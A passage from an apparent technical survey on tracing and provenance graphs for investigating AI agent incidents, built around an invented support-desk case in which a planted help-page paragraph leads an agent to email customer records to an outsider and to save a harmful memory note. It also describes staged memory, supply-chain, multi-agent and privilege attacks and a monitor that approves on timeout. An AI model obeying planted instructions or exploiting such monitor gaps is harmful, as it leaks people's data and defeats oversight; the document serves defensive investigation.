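An analyst who knows what the agent did still has to find out why the surrounding software allowed it. Goli asks for a record of the decision and its inputs, the policy version and any human approval, and wants a policy layer, rather than the model, to make and record the decision. AWS's suggested log entry has a field for "decision rationale". If the model writes that rationale, it is only a declared link, and it may explain why the agent wanted to send an email but not why it was permitted to.

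When a monitor checks an agent's tool calls, the trace should have separate values for an approval and a timeout. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analysis service, describes a check that an outside monitor can make on each tool call by an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents. If the monitor doesn't answer in time, the agent assumes approval and continues. An attacker who could slow the monitor down would therefore get the same result as one who fooled it. A log with only "allowed" and "blocked" would record a server outage in the same way as an approval.

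The trace needs another value for rules that only observe. Microsoft Defender ships with a default real-time protection rule in audit mode, which reports a suspicious action without stopping it. An analyst trying to work out whether data left the company needs to know whether a rule blocked the action or only would have blocked it.

When a human approves an action, the trace should also record what the approver saw, along with their name and the time. If a dialogue box had asked Okafor "Send reply?" without showing the recipient, her click would be weak evidence that she had agreed to send the twelve customer records to that person.

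A trace should record denied calls in as much detail as successful ones, because an analyst needs both to reconstruct the full sequence. AWS warns about developers logging errors but leaving out successful operations.

### Confirmed effects

A tool's reply is not always proof of an effect. An email tool may return "success" once it has queued a message, and the mail gateway may reject that message a second later. In the support-desk case, R6 proves the email was delivered because the gateway's own log shows that it delivered M-9037. The agent's trace needs to include that message number. Without it, the analyst has to match the two logs by time and could pick the wrong message if another left in the same second.

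One of Datadog's monitoring detections links a suspicious prompt to sensitive tool output in the same session. Levine and colleagues state that this link doesn't prove that any data left the environment, and that responders need a further event, such as a network request to an unauthorised destination.

A database's transaction log or a code repository's file history can confirm an effect, just as the mail gateway's log can. Operating-system records can do the same for programs that run on a company's own machines.

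### What Defender XDR exposed in November 2026

Microsoft's Defender XDR, which collects security data from across a company's systems, shows roughly what an analyst could get from a commercial product in late 2026. According to Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, a guide from the consultancy Compass Security, Defender covers agents built with three Microsoft tools (Copilot Studio, Foundry and Copilot Agent Builder), other companies' agents that use Microsoft's development kit, and certain agents on employees' computers.

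Each managed agent gets its own directory identity with owners and sign-in logs, which addresses the shared-account problem for agents that use it. Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* describes a searchable table of tool invocations, model calls and executions on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Microsoft also documents a second table that lists each registered agent's authentication, access controls, tools and knowledge sources.

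Together these cover much of the field list, but several gaps remain. Defender receives prompt text only if an administrator turns on "prompt evidence collection", and even then it receives only snippets, from which Microsoft reportedly removes sensitive information. The snippets may be enough to recognise an attack but not to replay it. Some of the features require an additional licence.

Defender's agent monitoring also excludes Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot, because Microsoft runs these assistants itself. Their activity goes to Purview, a separate compliance product, and a company can import it into Sentinel, Microsoft's log analysis service, through a connector. An analyst who searched only Defender's agent tables for the kind of file access that Korman described would find nothing, even if the audit log was working.

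Defender supported four local agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and two versions of GitHub Copilot. It reads their activity through hooks, which are points where the agent's maker lets other software observe it. If an agent has no hooks, Defender can inspect its network requests instead. This protection was still in the beta channel, and Scalzi advises testing it on a few devices first.

The hypothetical support agent would appear in these tables only if its developers had used a supported building tool or Microsoft's kit. If they had written their own harness and called a model provider directly, as some teams at Datadog did, they would have to supply the records themselves.

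### Four schemes compared

The table compares the four published schemes on the nine fields. The OpenTelemetry column describes the April 2026 agent conventions except where it gives a later change. The AWS column combines AWS's pages on tracing and logging.

| Field | OpenTelemetry | PROV-AGENT, from Souza and colleagues | AgentTrace, from AlSayyad and colleagues | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and requester | Text opt-in; no requester | Prompt; a person can be linked to the whole campaign of work, not to one request | Prompt, at least in excerpts; no requester | Session ID; no requester |
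| Agent and receiving account | Agent ID, name and version; no account | Agent ID and name; no account | Agent name; no account | Agent ID; cloud calls in a separate log |
| Model and instructions | Requested and responding model; instructions opt-in | Model, provider, settings and prompt | Model; prompt, at least in excerpts | Span for each model call; no field for instructions |
| Retrieved content | Data source ID; retrieval operation | Inputs to each tool, as linked objects | Source, with a summary of the response | Only as tool calls |
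| Tool definition, arguments and result | Definitions and call details | Arguments and results; no definition | Summaries of arguments and results; no definition | Span for each call; no field for arguments |
| Memory | Added by August 2026 | No separate type; earlier decisions can serve as inputs | Summaries of reads and writes | Span for each read and write |
| Policy decisions and approvals | Missing | Missing | Missing | Rationale; no approval |
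| Delegation | Parent spans | Several agents in one graph | Nested spans | Trace and correlation IDs in each message |
| Confirmed effect | Error type on failure | Links to later tasks in the workflow | Status and response summary | Outcome |

None of the four has a standard place for the individual requester, the receiving account and an approval. An analyst needs these fields to tell an authorised email from a theft. The omission is understandable, because a developer working out why an agent is slow or wrong rarely needs to know who was entitled to run it. Companies can add their own attributes, but then a detection rule written for one company's traces won't work on another's.

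PROV-AGENT is the strongest of the four at recording links. Its developers built it for scientific work and demonstrated it on a distributed workflow that mimics the control of a metal 3D printer, where an agent picks settings for each layer and each choice feeds into the next. The paper lists five questions that the graph can answer, such as where faulty data originated and which later outputs it reached. The query for how one decision "influenced" later activities follows "used" and "generated" links forward. Under the provenance survey's stricter definitions, this finds everything the decision could have influenced, not necessarily what it did. The demonstration involved no attacker, and the paper reports no measure of accuracy.

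AlSayyad and colleagues describe their package as having minimal overhead but report no measurements of speed, storage or detection. By design, a logging failure never stops the agent. If the package can't reach the tracing server, it writes to a local file, and if that also fails, the agent carries on without a record. This is sensible for a business but makes an investigator's job harder. For high-risk actions, a company could make the tool refuse to run until the log entry is safely written.

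Many deployments also record less than the OpenTelemetry column shows, because the fields were introduced over several versions. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reports that tool definitions and call details were added in version 1.38, MCP in 1.39 and the retrieval span in 1.40. OpenTelemetry told the makers of existing instrumentation based on version 1.36 or earlier not to change their default output, so that upgrades wouldn't break dashboards. A company can therefore install a recent library and still get traces in the old format until it sets an environment variable.

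In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. As of 21 August, according to Wang, the conventions still had "Development" status and the new repository had no official release. Each agent framework also needs its own instrumentation, which OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes as substantial engineering work. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

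Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began exporting OpenTelemetry traces from its platform in October 2026, as a public beta. This should make the model and agent spans easier to get. The approval and the mail gateway's delivery record will often be in other systems, so the company still has to link them to those spans.

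### Sampling and storage

Full traces are large, so companies usually save money by keeping only some of them. If the support company kept a random 1% of its runs, there would be a 1% chance that run 58c1 was among them. Investigators need both traces to reconstruct an attack that spans two sessions through delayed reuse. If the company samples them independently, the chance of having both is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000.

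AWS recommends keeping every trace for security-critical operations and a sample for routine ones. But a run may look routine when it starts. Okafor's request was an ordinary ticket, and nothing at 09:14:02 showed that the agent would email twelve customers' details to a stranger. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that matter for sampling and that software should supply when a span begins: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. For the span that opens a run, none of these shows whether the run will reach a sink.

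It is safer for the company to decide which traces to keep after each run has finished. It should keep the trace if the agent sent, changed or deleted anything outside the model, or if it wrote to memory, since a run that looks harmless may have stored text that causes trouble later. The company has to hold every trace for a short time, but it can then delete most of the read-only ones.

The choice can also depend on the agent. Levine and colleagues prioritized chat agents that take input from customers and can act for users. They treated separately the agents that only score stored conversations, because these can't call tools and the conversations they read are full of text that sets off prompt-injection alerts.

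Much of the volume is repetition. Each model call includes most of the text of the call before it, so a naive log stores the same help page again and again. Take an invented run of 40 model calls, in which the first input is 10,000 tokens long and each later input adds 2,000. Storing every input in full takes

40 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 1,960,000 tokens.

Storing each piece of text once takes 10,000 + 39 × 2,000 = 88,000 tokens, about 4.5% as much. At four bytes per token and 10,000 runs a day, the two approaches need roughly 78 and 3.5 gigabytes a day. To support replay, the smaller version must also record, for each step, an ordered list of the pieces the model received.

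System prompts, the standing instructions that an application sends with each request, made up 69% of all input tokens in the customer traces that Datadog analysed. They rarely change between runs, so a company could probably store each version once and refer to it by number in each trace. Datadog's figure suggests that this would save a worthwhile amount of storage.

How long to keep the records is a separate decision. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs, and one to seven years for compliance logs. Prompts and tool results can easily end up in the debugging category, because developers are usually the ones who read them. Goli mentions an OpenAI agent that gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. The agency responsible didn't hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. By then, records of the access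 kept for 14 days would have been deleted ten weeks earlier, and records kept for 90 days would have had six days left.

Removing personal data before storage can also remove evidence. AWS recommends redacting log entries automatically before they are written to disk, and an email address is personal data. A filter that masks every address would remove verify@ledgerdesk.example, the most useful clue in R5. Masking the customers' details in the body but keeping the recipient would be more useful to the analyst.

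Another option is to keep a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. One engineer's individual draft at the IETF, the internet's standards body, proposes a common agent log format that stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of raw personal data. An analyst with a saved copy of version 7 could use the hash to confirm that the model had received exactly that text. If no copy was saved, no one could use the hash to find a planted sentence or replay the step.

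### A minimum record for the support desk

The following would be enough to begin a proper investigation of run 58c1. Details not in R1 to R6 are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Value for run 58c1 | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Please answer ticket T-4821", from m.okafor at 09:14:02, with the full text of the ticket | Whether Okafor or the customer asked for the email |
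| Identities | m.okafor; support-agent and its owner; svc-support and its permissions at 09:14 | Who acted, for whom, and with what access |
| Model and instructions | Requested and responding model, settings, and version 31 of the instructions | Whether the analyst can rerun the step |
| Retrieved content | Page H-112, version 7, at 09:14:06; the text as the model received it; the author of each paragraph | Who could have planted an instruction |
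| Tool calls | Tool definitions, and full arguments and results for R4 and R5 | What the agent asked for and what it got |
| Memory | No reads, no writes | Whether other sessions are involved |
| Policy | Version 12 of the email rule allowed the recipient automatically; no human approval | Why nothing stopped the email |
| Delegation | None | Whether another agent contributed |
| Effect | Message M-9037, delivered to ledgerdesk.example at 09:14:20 | Whether the data left the company |

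The record should say "none" where nothing happened. If the memory row were blank, the analyst couldn't tell whether the agent had no stored notes or the software hadn't logged them. The model's inputs at each step can be recorded as references to the stored texts, which keeps the record small. The customer details need tighter access controls than the rest, so the company might store them separately and put only a reference in the trace.

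With these fields, the analyst can check the innocent explanations in a few minutes. Okafor's request doesn't name a recipient. If the ledgerdesk.example address appears in paragraph nine of version 7 but not in the ticket, the page is the only visible source of the address. The page history lists guest-3051 as the author of that paragraph. The analyst can then replay the step without paragraph nine to see whether the agent still proposes the email.

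## How a graph of traces, identities, data, tools and policies exposes a path of influence

The minimum record for run 58c1 covers only that run. To find which other runs read the edited help page, and which customers those runs exposed, the analyst has to join the agent's traces to one another and to records from other systems, such as the help site's list of contributors and the rules on the mail gateway.

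In a graph, each person, document version, tool call, customer record and policy is one node, however many logs mention it. Two runs that read version 7 of H-112 link to the same node, so the analyst can follow the links from one run to the other.

### A query that starts from the email

Part of the support company's graph might look like this. The details beyond R1 to R6 are again fictional.

| From | Edge | To | What joins them |
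|---|---|---|---|
| guest-3051 | wrote | H-112, version 7 | Page version in R1 |
| H-112, version 7 | entered the context of | Model step before R5 | Page version and run ID in R3 |
| Twelve customer records | entered the context of | Model step before R5 | Run ID in R4 |
| Model step before R5 | produced | Email call | Run ID in R5 |
| Email rule, version 12 | allowed | Email call | Policy log |
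| Email call | sent | Message M-9037 | Message number in R5 and R6 |

The analyst starts at message M-9037 and works backwards to the email call, then to the model step that produced the call. That step had four main inputs: Okafor's request, the ticket, version 7 of the page and the customer records. Tracing each input to its supplier identifies Okafor, the customer, guest-3051 and the company's database as possible origins of the email. This shows that the guest's paragraph could have influenced the email, but the analyst needs replay to show that it did.

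Next the analyst follows the graph forward from version 7, through every run that had it in context and everything those runs produced. Suppose version 7 stayed up until Wednesday noon and 40 runs read it. Three of them, including 58c1, sent mail to ledgerdesk.example with the details of 12, 9 and 14 customers. Four customers appear twice, so the three emails exposed 31 people. Another of the 40 runs sent nothing unusual but saved an instruction to memory to attach the affected customers' details before closing an export ticket. On Friday, with version 6 back on the site, a new run read that instruction and replied to one customer with the details of eight others attached.

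The analyst finds Friday's run by following the path from the page to the first run, then to the note, then to the run that read it. A search for runs that opened version 7 would miss Friday's run. A search for the ledgerdesk.example address would also miss it, because the note didn't contain that address.

The analyst then checks identity, permission and data class along the path. The help site lets guest-3051 correct pages, but the company never authorised outside contributors to set procedures for customer data. Every access check passed because the service account had permission to read the records and send mail, and version 12 of the email rule automatically allowed the recipient. The data was personal, and the recipient was neither one of the twelve customers nor a contractor. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone who lacks authority causes a program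 that has it to act on their behalf.

The company could turn these checks into a standing rule. It would flag any path from text that outsiders can edit to an outgoing message containing personal data about someone other than the recipient, unless an employee approved the recipient. Without the conditions about the recipient, the rule would match nearly every run, because the agent reads the help site and emails customers all day.

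The analyst would have learned much less from separate detectors. A prompt filter would rightly have passed Okafor's request, and would probably have passed the help page, since it read like an ordinary procedure. The database's access log would have shown an authorised account reading twelve records. A network alert might have flagged ledgerdesk.example as a domain the company had never written to, though a support desk writes to new domains every week. An analyst who followed up that alert would have learned where the data went but not why, and might well have blocked the domain, closed the case and left version 7 on the help site.

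In practice some edges will be missing, for example because a tool returned a document without an identifier. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a design for restricting agents according to provenance, treats any source it can't match to a known node as adversarial. It also measures how far back the untrusted material goes. For an argument with a set of sources S,

depth(S) = the maximum, over each call c in S, of: 0 if c used a trusted tool; otherwise 1 + the largest depth among c's own arguments.

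If the agent retrieved H-112 with a search term from Okafor's request, the recipient's address in R5 has depth 1. If it had followed a link to H-112 from another page that outsiders can edit, the depth would be 2.

### Agent-BOM

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, published in May, turn this kind of query into a general scheme. They call it Agent-BOM, after the software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components in a program. Agent-BOM adds a record of what the agent did with its components. Formally it is a graph

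B = (A, V, E, α),

where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the directed edges, and α a function that attaches security attributes to nodes and edges, such as a source's trust level or whether a user confirmed an action.

The nodes form two layers. The static layer contains capabilities that exist before a run starts: the agent's configuration and code, its model, prompts, tools and skills, and its long-term memory. The runtime layer contains the stages of a run: external inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and the observations that come back. In run 58c1, the goal would be to answer the ticket, the context would include version 7, the decision would be to send the details for verification, and the action would be the email call.

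Some edges connect nodes within a layer, such as an agent and a tool it loads, or a context and the decision it leads to. Others connect nodes in different layers, such as an action and the tool it invokes or the memory it writes to. A third group connects agents that exchange messages, delegate tasks or share memory. Long-term memory is in the static layer, so it persists after the run ends. A write in one session and a read in a later session connect to the same memory node, and the graph would link Friday's reply to Monday's edit through that node.

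Li and colleagues want an auditor to be able to answer six questions from the graph. The answers in the table are for the support desk.

| Audit question | Answer at the support desk |
|---|---|
| Where does the risk enter? | Version 7 of H-112 |
| How does it develop during the run? | From the page to the context, then to a decision to send the details |
| Does it persist? | Yes, in the note that another run saved |
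| Does it spread to other agents? | No; only one agent was involved |
| Why did the dangerous action happen? | The planted procedure, if replay confirms it |
| What harm has already occurred? | The gateway delivered M-9037 |

An audit rule has four parts, which match the four stages of a query: an entry point, a backward trace, a forward trace and a set of conditions for judging the path. The rule for tool misuse starts at a tool, traces back to the decision and context behind the call, then traces forward to the result. It reports a violation if the call had high-risk parameters, untrusted context influenced them, and the effect went beyond the task. Li and colleagues write ten such rules, one for each of the top ten risks for agentic applications listed by OWASP, a software security organisation.

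Traversing the graph is ordinary graph search, but a person or a system has to judge whether an effect "went beyond the task" or a goal has drifted from the user's request. The reasoning nodes also depend on text the model wrote, so an edge from a stated reason to an action may show only a link the model declared, not the action's actual cause.

To test the scheme, Li and colleagues wrote a plugin for OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands, send email and keep memories. Using GPT-5 as the agent's model, they reproduced four attacks that together cover all ten risks.

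In the memory attack, the attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule as a user preference, then retrieved it in a later session and ran the command. The audit traced the command back through memory to the original input.

The supply-chain attack used a weather skill with hidden code that read sensitive local files and sent them to an outside address. The researchers had also edited the agent's memory so that the agent would invoke the skill at the start of every session. Here the audit started in the static layer, where the skill's code didn't match its description, and moved forward to the run that executed the code.

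For the multi-agent attack, the researchers set up a planner and two executors and tampered with the goal on its way to one executor. The message record showed an integrity violation. The audit compared the sender's goal with the goal that arrived to find what had changed, then followed the altered task to the next agent.

The privilege attack began with a malicious agent whose system prompt contained a claim of authority to send email without confirmation. It passed this claim to a second agent, which stored it as a user preference. Later a user asked the second agent to send an email, and it did so without confirmation. The tool call alone would look legitimate because the user had requested an email, and the only thing the agent lacked permission to do was skip the confirmation.

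Li and colleagues conclude that Agent-BOM can "accurately reconstruct" stealthy attack chains, but their evidence is four attacks they staged themselves. They report no benign runs, no false-alarm rate and no measured baseline, such as an analyst or model working from the plain logs. They do compare Agent-BOM with nine other kinds of record, including logs and traces, and give it full marks on all six questions, but these are their own ratings of what each format can express. The demonstrations are decent evidence that one graph can represent quite different attacks. They don't show how often the ten rules would match a support desk's ordinary work, which an analyst would need to know before switching the rules on.

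The graph can only include what the instrumentation records. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can't tamper with the collection or storage of the records, and they acknowledge that the graph will be partial if a framework doesn't expose how it assembled the context.

### Possible paths in program code

An analyst can also get a graph from the agent's source code, without running the agent. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), an October preprint, describes AgentSecGraph, a program that looks for sensitive operations in the code, such as running a command or writing a file, and builds a small graph around each.

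Cui's motivating example has three agent tools with the same command-running operation. One passes the agent's input straight to the command. Another overwrites the input with a constant first, so the agent can't affect what runs. The last checks the input against a list of allowed commands. A scanner that looked only for the operation would report all three alike. AgentSecGraph instead records a context for each operation o,

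C(o) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩,

which covers its relevance to the agent (R), the source of its input (S), the dependency between them (D), any trust boundary the data crosses (T), privileges (P), guards (G) and the external effect (E).

Most of the edge names start with "may", as in `may_data_depend_on` and `may_guard`. They describe what the code appears to allow, which can differ from what happened in a given run. For the support agent, such a graph could show that text from the help site can reach the model and that the model's output can set an email's recipient. Both would be true of run 58c1 and of the thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong, whereas a trace records which path the agent took on Tuesday at 09:14.

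Cui ran the tool on 67 public repositories of agent software. In 50.8 minutes on a laptop, it found 23,866 candidate operations, most of which are probably legitimate features. It found evidence that 41.15% of them depended on some source and that 12.88% had a guard. In a separate exercise, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in a controlled setting. One was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or limits on use. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate, but they show that a possible path may not be a real weakness.

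The tool can also miss paths. It found dependency evidence for 84% of file writes, but only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser actions. These calls and actions include many of the operations an agent uses to affect other systems. The tool recovered no evidence about privileges. In a test on nine cases, the full graph kept 91.1% of the relevant context, while a view of the operation alone kept 20.0%, but Cui had built that view by leaving the context out.

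The code graph is probably most useful as a check on the traces. If the code graph shows that a retry routine with no logging can call the email tool, the agent could have sent an email without recording a span. A path that appears in the trace but not in the code graph may point to a plugin that the agent loaded while running.

### Graphs from ordinary logs, and rules without a graph

Companies that didn't instrument their agents may still be able to rebuild part of a graph. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that works from plain chronological logs. It draws a firm edge when an identifier, filename or web address from one tool's output reappears in the arguments of a later call. It treats weaker matches, such as shared values or search terms, only as candidates. A language model then proposes corrections to the draft graph. The system keeps these kinds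 of edge distinct, so an analyst can see which links rest on exact matches and which on a model's judgement.

At the support desk, AgentTrails might detect the address that appears in both the help page and the email, probably as a weaker match because it was in the page's text. It would have more trouble detecting the influence of a paragraph that changed the agent's decision if the agent copied none of its text. Wu and colleagues demonstrate the prototype on a physics calculation and a gene analysis, neither of which involves an attack. They have annotated 10 traces by hand with 234 correct edges and describe the first results as promising, but they have not finished the full evaluation.

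A much simpler approach links events by session, as Datadog's detection rule does when it connects a prompt flagged as attempted data theft to sensitive tool output. Levine and colleagues limited the rule to credentials and certain kinds of personal data, because agents handle ordinary email addresses all the time. In their example, an attacker asks a customer support agent for somebody's payment information, and the agent then prepares a call to the customer records tool. Support agents look up records constantly, so the lookup is suspicious only when linked to the request.

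A match shows only that two events share a session. The prompt may not have caused the lookup, and a guardrail may have masked the data in the reply. The rule would probably have missed run 58c1, since Okafor's prompt was benign and contact details may fall outside the chosen data types. Levine and colleagues don't report how many alerts the rule produced or how many were real.

### Whether an ordered log would do as well

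The log alone would probably be enough to explain run 58c1. The run has six records, most of which share a run ID, so a careful analyst could sort them by time and work out what happened. A model could do the same in seconds. A graph that software builds from a log contains inferences from the existing records but no new evidence, so it can help only by making the relevant records easier to find or connect.

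The closest measurements of how much a graph helps come from debugging rather than security. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the step that caused an agent's task to fail. On a benchmark of 184 failed runs, a model that read the whole log at once picked the exact step 17.9% of the time. The same model reached 52.7% with DeFA, which splits up the log, builds dependency graphs and traces the error through them. With only the graphs removed, it reached 36.4%. The graphs account for about 16 points of the 35-point gain, and more careful reading accounts for the rest.

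Other results in the same paper are more favourable to the plain log. On a newer benchmark the gap was smaller, 69.7% against 80.3%. On the original benchmark, the plain log put the model within three steps of the error 68.5% of the time, against 71.7% for DeFA. With a different model, the plain log did slightly better than DeFA. An analyst who can read a few neighbouring steps would therefore lose little by skipping the graph. On the longest runs, of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

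*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) also reports that, on longer runs, giving a model a causal graph without further guidance made it better at finding the faulty step but worse at finding the responsible agent. The paper suggests that the extra information overloaded the model.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on operating-system logs from simulated attacks and harmless activity. The models received some logs both in raw form and as a list of graph edges, each recording which process did what to which object. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with raw logs as with edges on all four tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick did better with edges on all four. The comparison used only six to ten scenarios per task and models that are now well behind the frontier. The edges were also in time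 order, so the comparison mainly tested a shorter format, and no model had to query a graph.

The shorter format does matter when logs are large. One of the simulated attacks produced 1.2 million raw log lines and about 5,200 graph edges. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), which matches system events to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, reports that raw logs overflowed a local model's context window in more than half of cases. People also struggle with long logs. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) condenses traces of coding agents from an average of 35,664 lines to about 35 nodes, with preliminary evidence that this helps users diagnose a run. *Atlas* (2026) found that researchers reviewing long runs drew their own dependency graphs when the order of the log didn't suit their question.

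Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, counted the log steps between an injected instruction and a later sensitive action in 454 such pairs from runs in a test environment. They then added edges for recorded relationships, such as a note that the agent wrote at step 6 and read at step 24, and counted again. The median distance fell from 23 steps to 12. Extra edges cannot lengthen the shortest path, so some drop was likely, but this one was large. In shorter banking runs, where the median distance was only 5, the extra edges shortened the path in only a third of pairs, under a stricter way of building the graph.

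A short path in the graph gives an analyst a better place to look, but it doesn't measure risk. Hossain and Haldar found no significant association between the size of the drop and whether the attack succeeded, after controlling for log distance, attack type and model.

The plain log looks weakest when an attack spans many sessions. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, gave a Claude model the complete log of incoming messages for 26 such attacks, and it caught 23. After another model reworded individual sessions to look like authorised work, the Claude model caught 13. Every log fit in the context window, so the model had all the evidence. In six of the reworded attacks, a model that judged one session at a time caught something that the model with the full log missed, apparently because the harmless sessions obscured it.

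A list of the 50 most surprising messages worked better in that experiment. From it, the same model caught 25 of the original attacks and 19 of the reworded ones, but it also wrongly flagged 3 of the 14 harder harmless scenarios. The data was synthetic, the samples were small and all the models came from one company, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, the results suggest that a model does better when something first selects what it should read. Walking a graph is another way to make that selection, but Azarafrooz didn't compare it with the list.

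The objection seems right for short runs and partly right for long ones. Settling it would require an experiment that gives analysts the same agent attacks with and without a graph and measures how many they solve, and no study here has done that.

### Queries that need a graph

The trace records whether run 58c1 read version 7, and one join between two logs finds who wrote that version. Following the text forward from the page is harder because nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take. The text may go from the page to a run, then to a note, another run and a different agent. The query has to keep following links until it finds nothing new. Ordinary databases can do this with recursive queries, so the company doesn't have to buy a graph database, but it does need to have recorded the links.

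The graph can show a path across sessions, such as the one to Friday's run, only if the trace links memory writes to reads. To follow a path across agents, an analyst needs each message both as sent and as received. In Li and colleagues' multi-agent attack, comparing the sender's goal with the message that arrived showed how the attacker had changed the task.

Shared data is the easiest link to overlook. Azarafrooz points out that a database row, a shared file or a scheduler's queue can carry an attack from one session to the next, often with no record linking the value to the prompt that produced it. An agent might write a customer's secret into a summary in a shared file, and another agent might send the summary out a week later as a status update. Both traces can be complete and still have no run ID in common, so the graph has to connect them through the file.

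Forward walks can also return far too many runs. If five later runs read each piece of text, and each of those runs writes one new piece, four rounds reach 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 runs, most of which will be harmless. The analyst can limit the number of steps or follow only branches that end in a sink, then use replay to discard links where the text made no difference.

Some related attacks have no path between them in the graph. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) considers one attacker who plants separate instructions for several independent agents that share no memory or runtime. If the person behind guest-3051 had edited another company's help site under a different name, the support company's graph would contain no edge to that attack, however good its logging. An investigator could connect the two attacks only by comparing them and inferring a common author from similarities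 such as matching recipients or similar wording.

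## Experiments on tracing untrusted content into tool calls

Replaying every candidate path in a graph would take a great many model calls. Several research groups have built programs that pick out the real paths automatically, and have tested them on staged attacks where the groups knew the right answer. Of these programs, NeuroTaint reads the trace of a finished run, while FIDES and Agent-Sentry work during the run and can stop a tool call before it happens.

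### How NeuroTaint audits a finished run

NeuroTaint, by Cai and colleagues, needs the user's prompts, the model's reasoning text, tool calls and their results, and memory operations. The operator also supplies a policy file that lists which tools are sources and which are sinks. At the support desk, the help-site search would be a source and the email tool a sink.

The program builds a graph with one node for each tool call. When a source tool returns some text, NeuroTaint attaches a label to it,

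λ = ⟨id, t_src, σ⟩,

where id and t_src identify the event that produced the text and σ is a confidence between 0 and 1. The edges of the graph carry these labels forward from call to call.

When the agent writes a note to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it, and at the end of the session it saves the whole graph to disk. A later session that retrieves the note also retrieves its labels. In Friday's run at the support desk, the saved instruction to attach customers' details would return with a label pointing to H-112. Retrieval alone doesn't raise an alarm. NeuroTaint waits until the agent calls a sink, then looks for evidence that labelled text reached or affected the call.

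It looks for content first, using four tests that run from the most exact to the most general:

- NeuroTaint adds a random string to whatever a source tool returns. If the string turns up in the sink's arguments, the model copied it from that text.
- It measures the longest sequence of characters that the two texts share, divided by the length of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
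- It converts both texts to vectors that represent their meaning and measures how closely they align. The threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for text that came from memory or a document store.
- It splits a long source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each chunk with the sink separately.

In run 58c1, the recipient argument is a 25-character address. If the help page contains the whole address, the ratio in the second test is 25/25 = 1 and the program doesn't need to check further. If the model had instead reworded the planted paragraph, the program would have to compare the page and the email by meaning. Most of the page is about invoice exports, so the page as a whole might not resemble the email much. The program compares by chunks so that it can find a short planted passage in a long page.

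The random string has to be added while the agent is running, so a company that only has old traces can't use this method. The string also changes what the model reads.

If none of the four tests finds anything, NeuroTaint checks for control influence. It replaces the labelled text with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and prompts a judge model to predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. This is the predicted version of replay described earlier. The judge also gives a confidence score, which Cai and colleagues say is not a calibrated probability.

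The order of the tests matters because NeuroTaint doesn't apply the removal test to texts that already match. If two texts match only because they share a topic, it reports a path without checking whether one depended on the other.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled which source had influenced which sink, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. Half the scenarios are designed so that content from the source reaches the sink or changes the agent's decision to use it, and the other half so that it does neither. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, and each scenario ran five times. A scenario counted as detected if the program flagged at least three of the runs.

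NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real paths and raised 16 false alarms, which gives the precision of 0.921, recall of 0.935 and F1 of 0.928 reported earlier. FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.522. The table groups the benchmark's thirteen scenario families.

| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content propagation | 130 | 122 | 86 |
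| Control influence | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Delayed reuse | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No path, ordinary controls | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| No path, but source and sink share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No path, and the model could have known the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint does about equally well on all three kinds of flow. In seven of its 13 misses, the agent had reworded the content several times.

The most worrying result in the table is that NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 same-topic cases. These cases make up only 3.5% of TaintBench, so they barely lower the precision. If half of the 200 harmless scenarios had been same-topic cases and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, precision would have been at most 187/287, or about 0.65. This matters for settings such as a support desk, where the ticket, the help page and the reply nearly always share a topic.

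Cai and colleagues ran NeuroTaint with every part switched on and grouped the real paths by the kind of evidence needed to find them. It found all 75 paths that needed only a copied marker, a shared string or a matching fragment, 75 of the 85 that needed similarity of meaning, and 37 of the 40 that needed the judge. The researchers call these ablation results and cite them as proof that each part is needed, but an ablation tests a program with one part switched off, which this experiment did not do. If the text tests would have caught none of the 37 paths in the last group, removing the judge would cut recall from 0.935 to 0.75. The researchers did vary the thresholds one at a time over nearby values, and F1 changed little.

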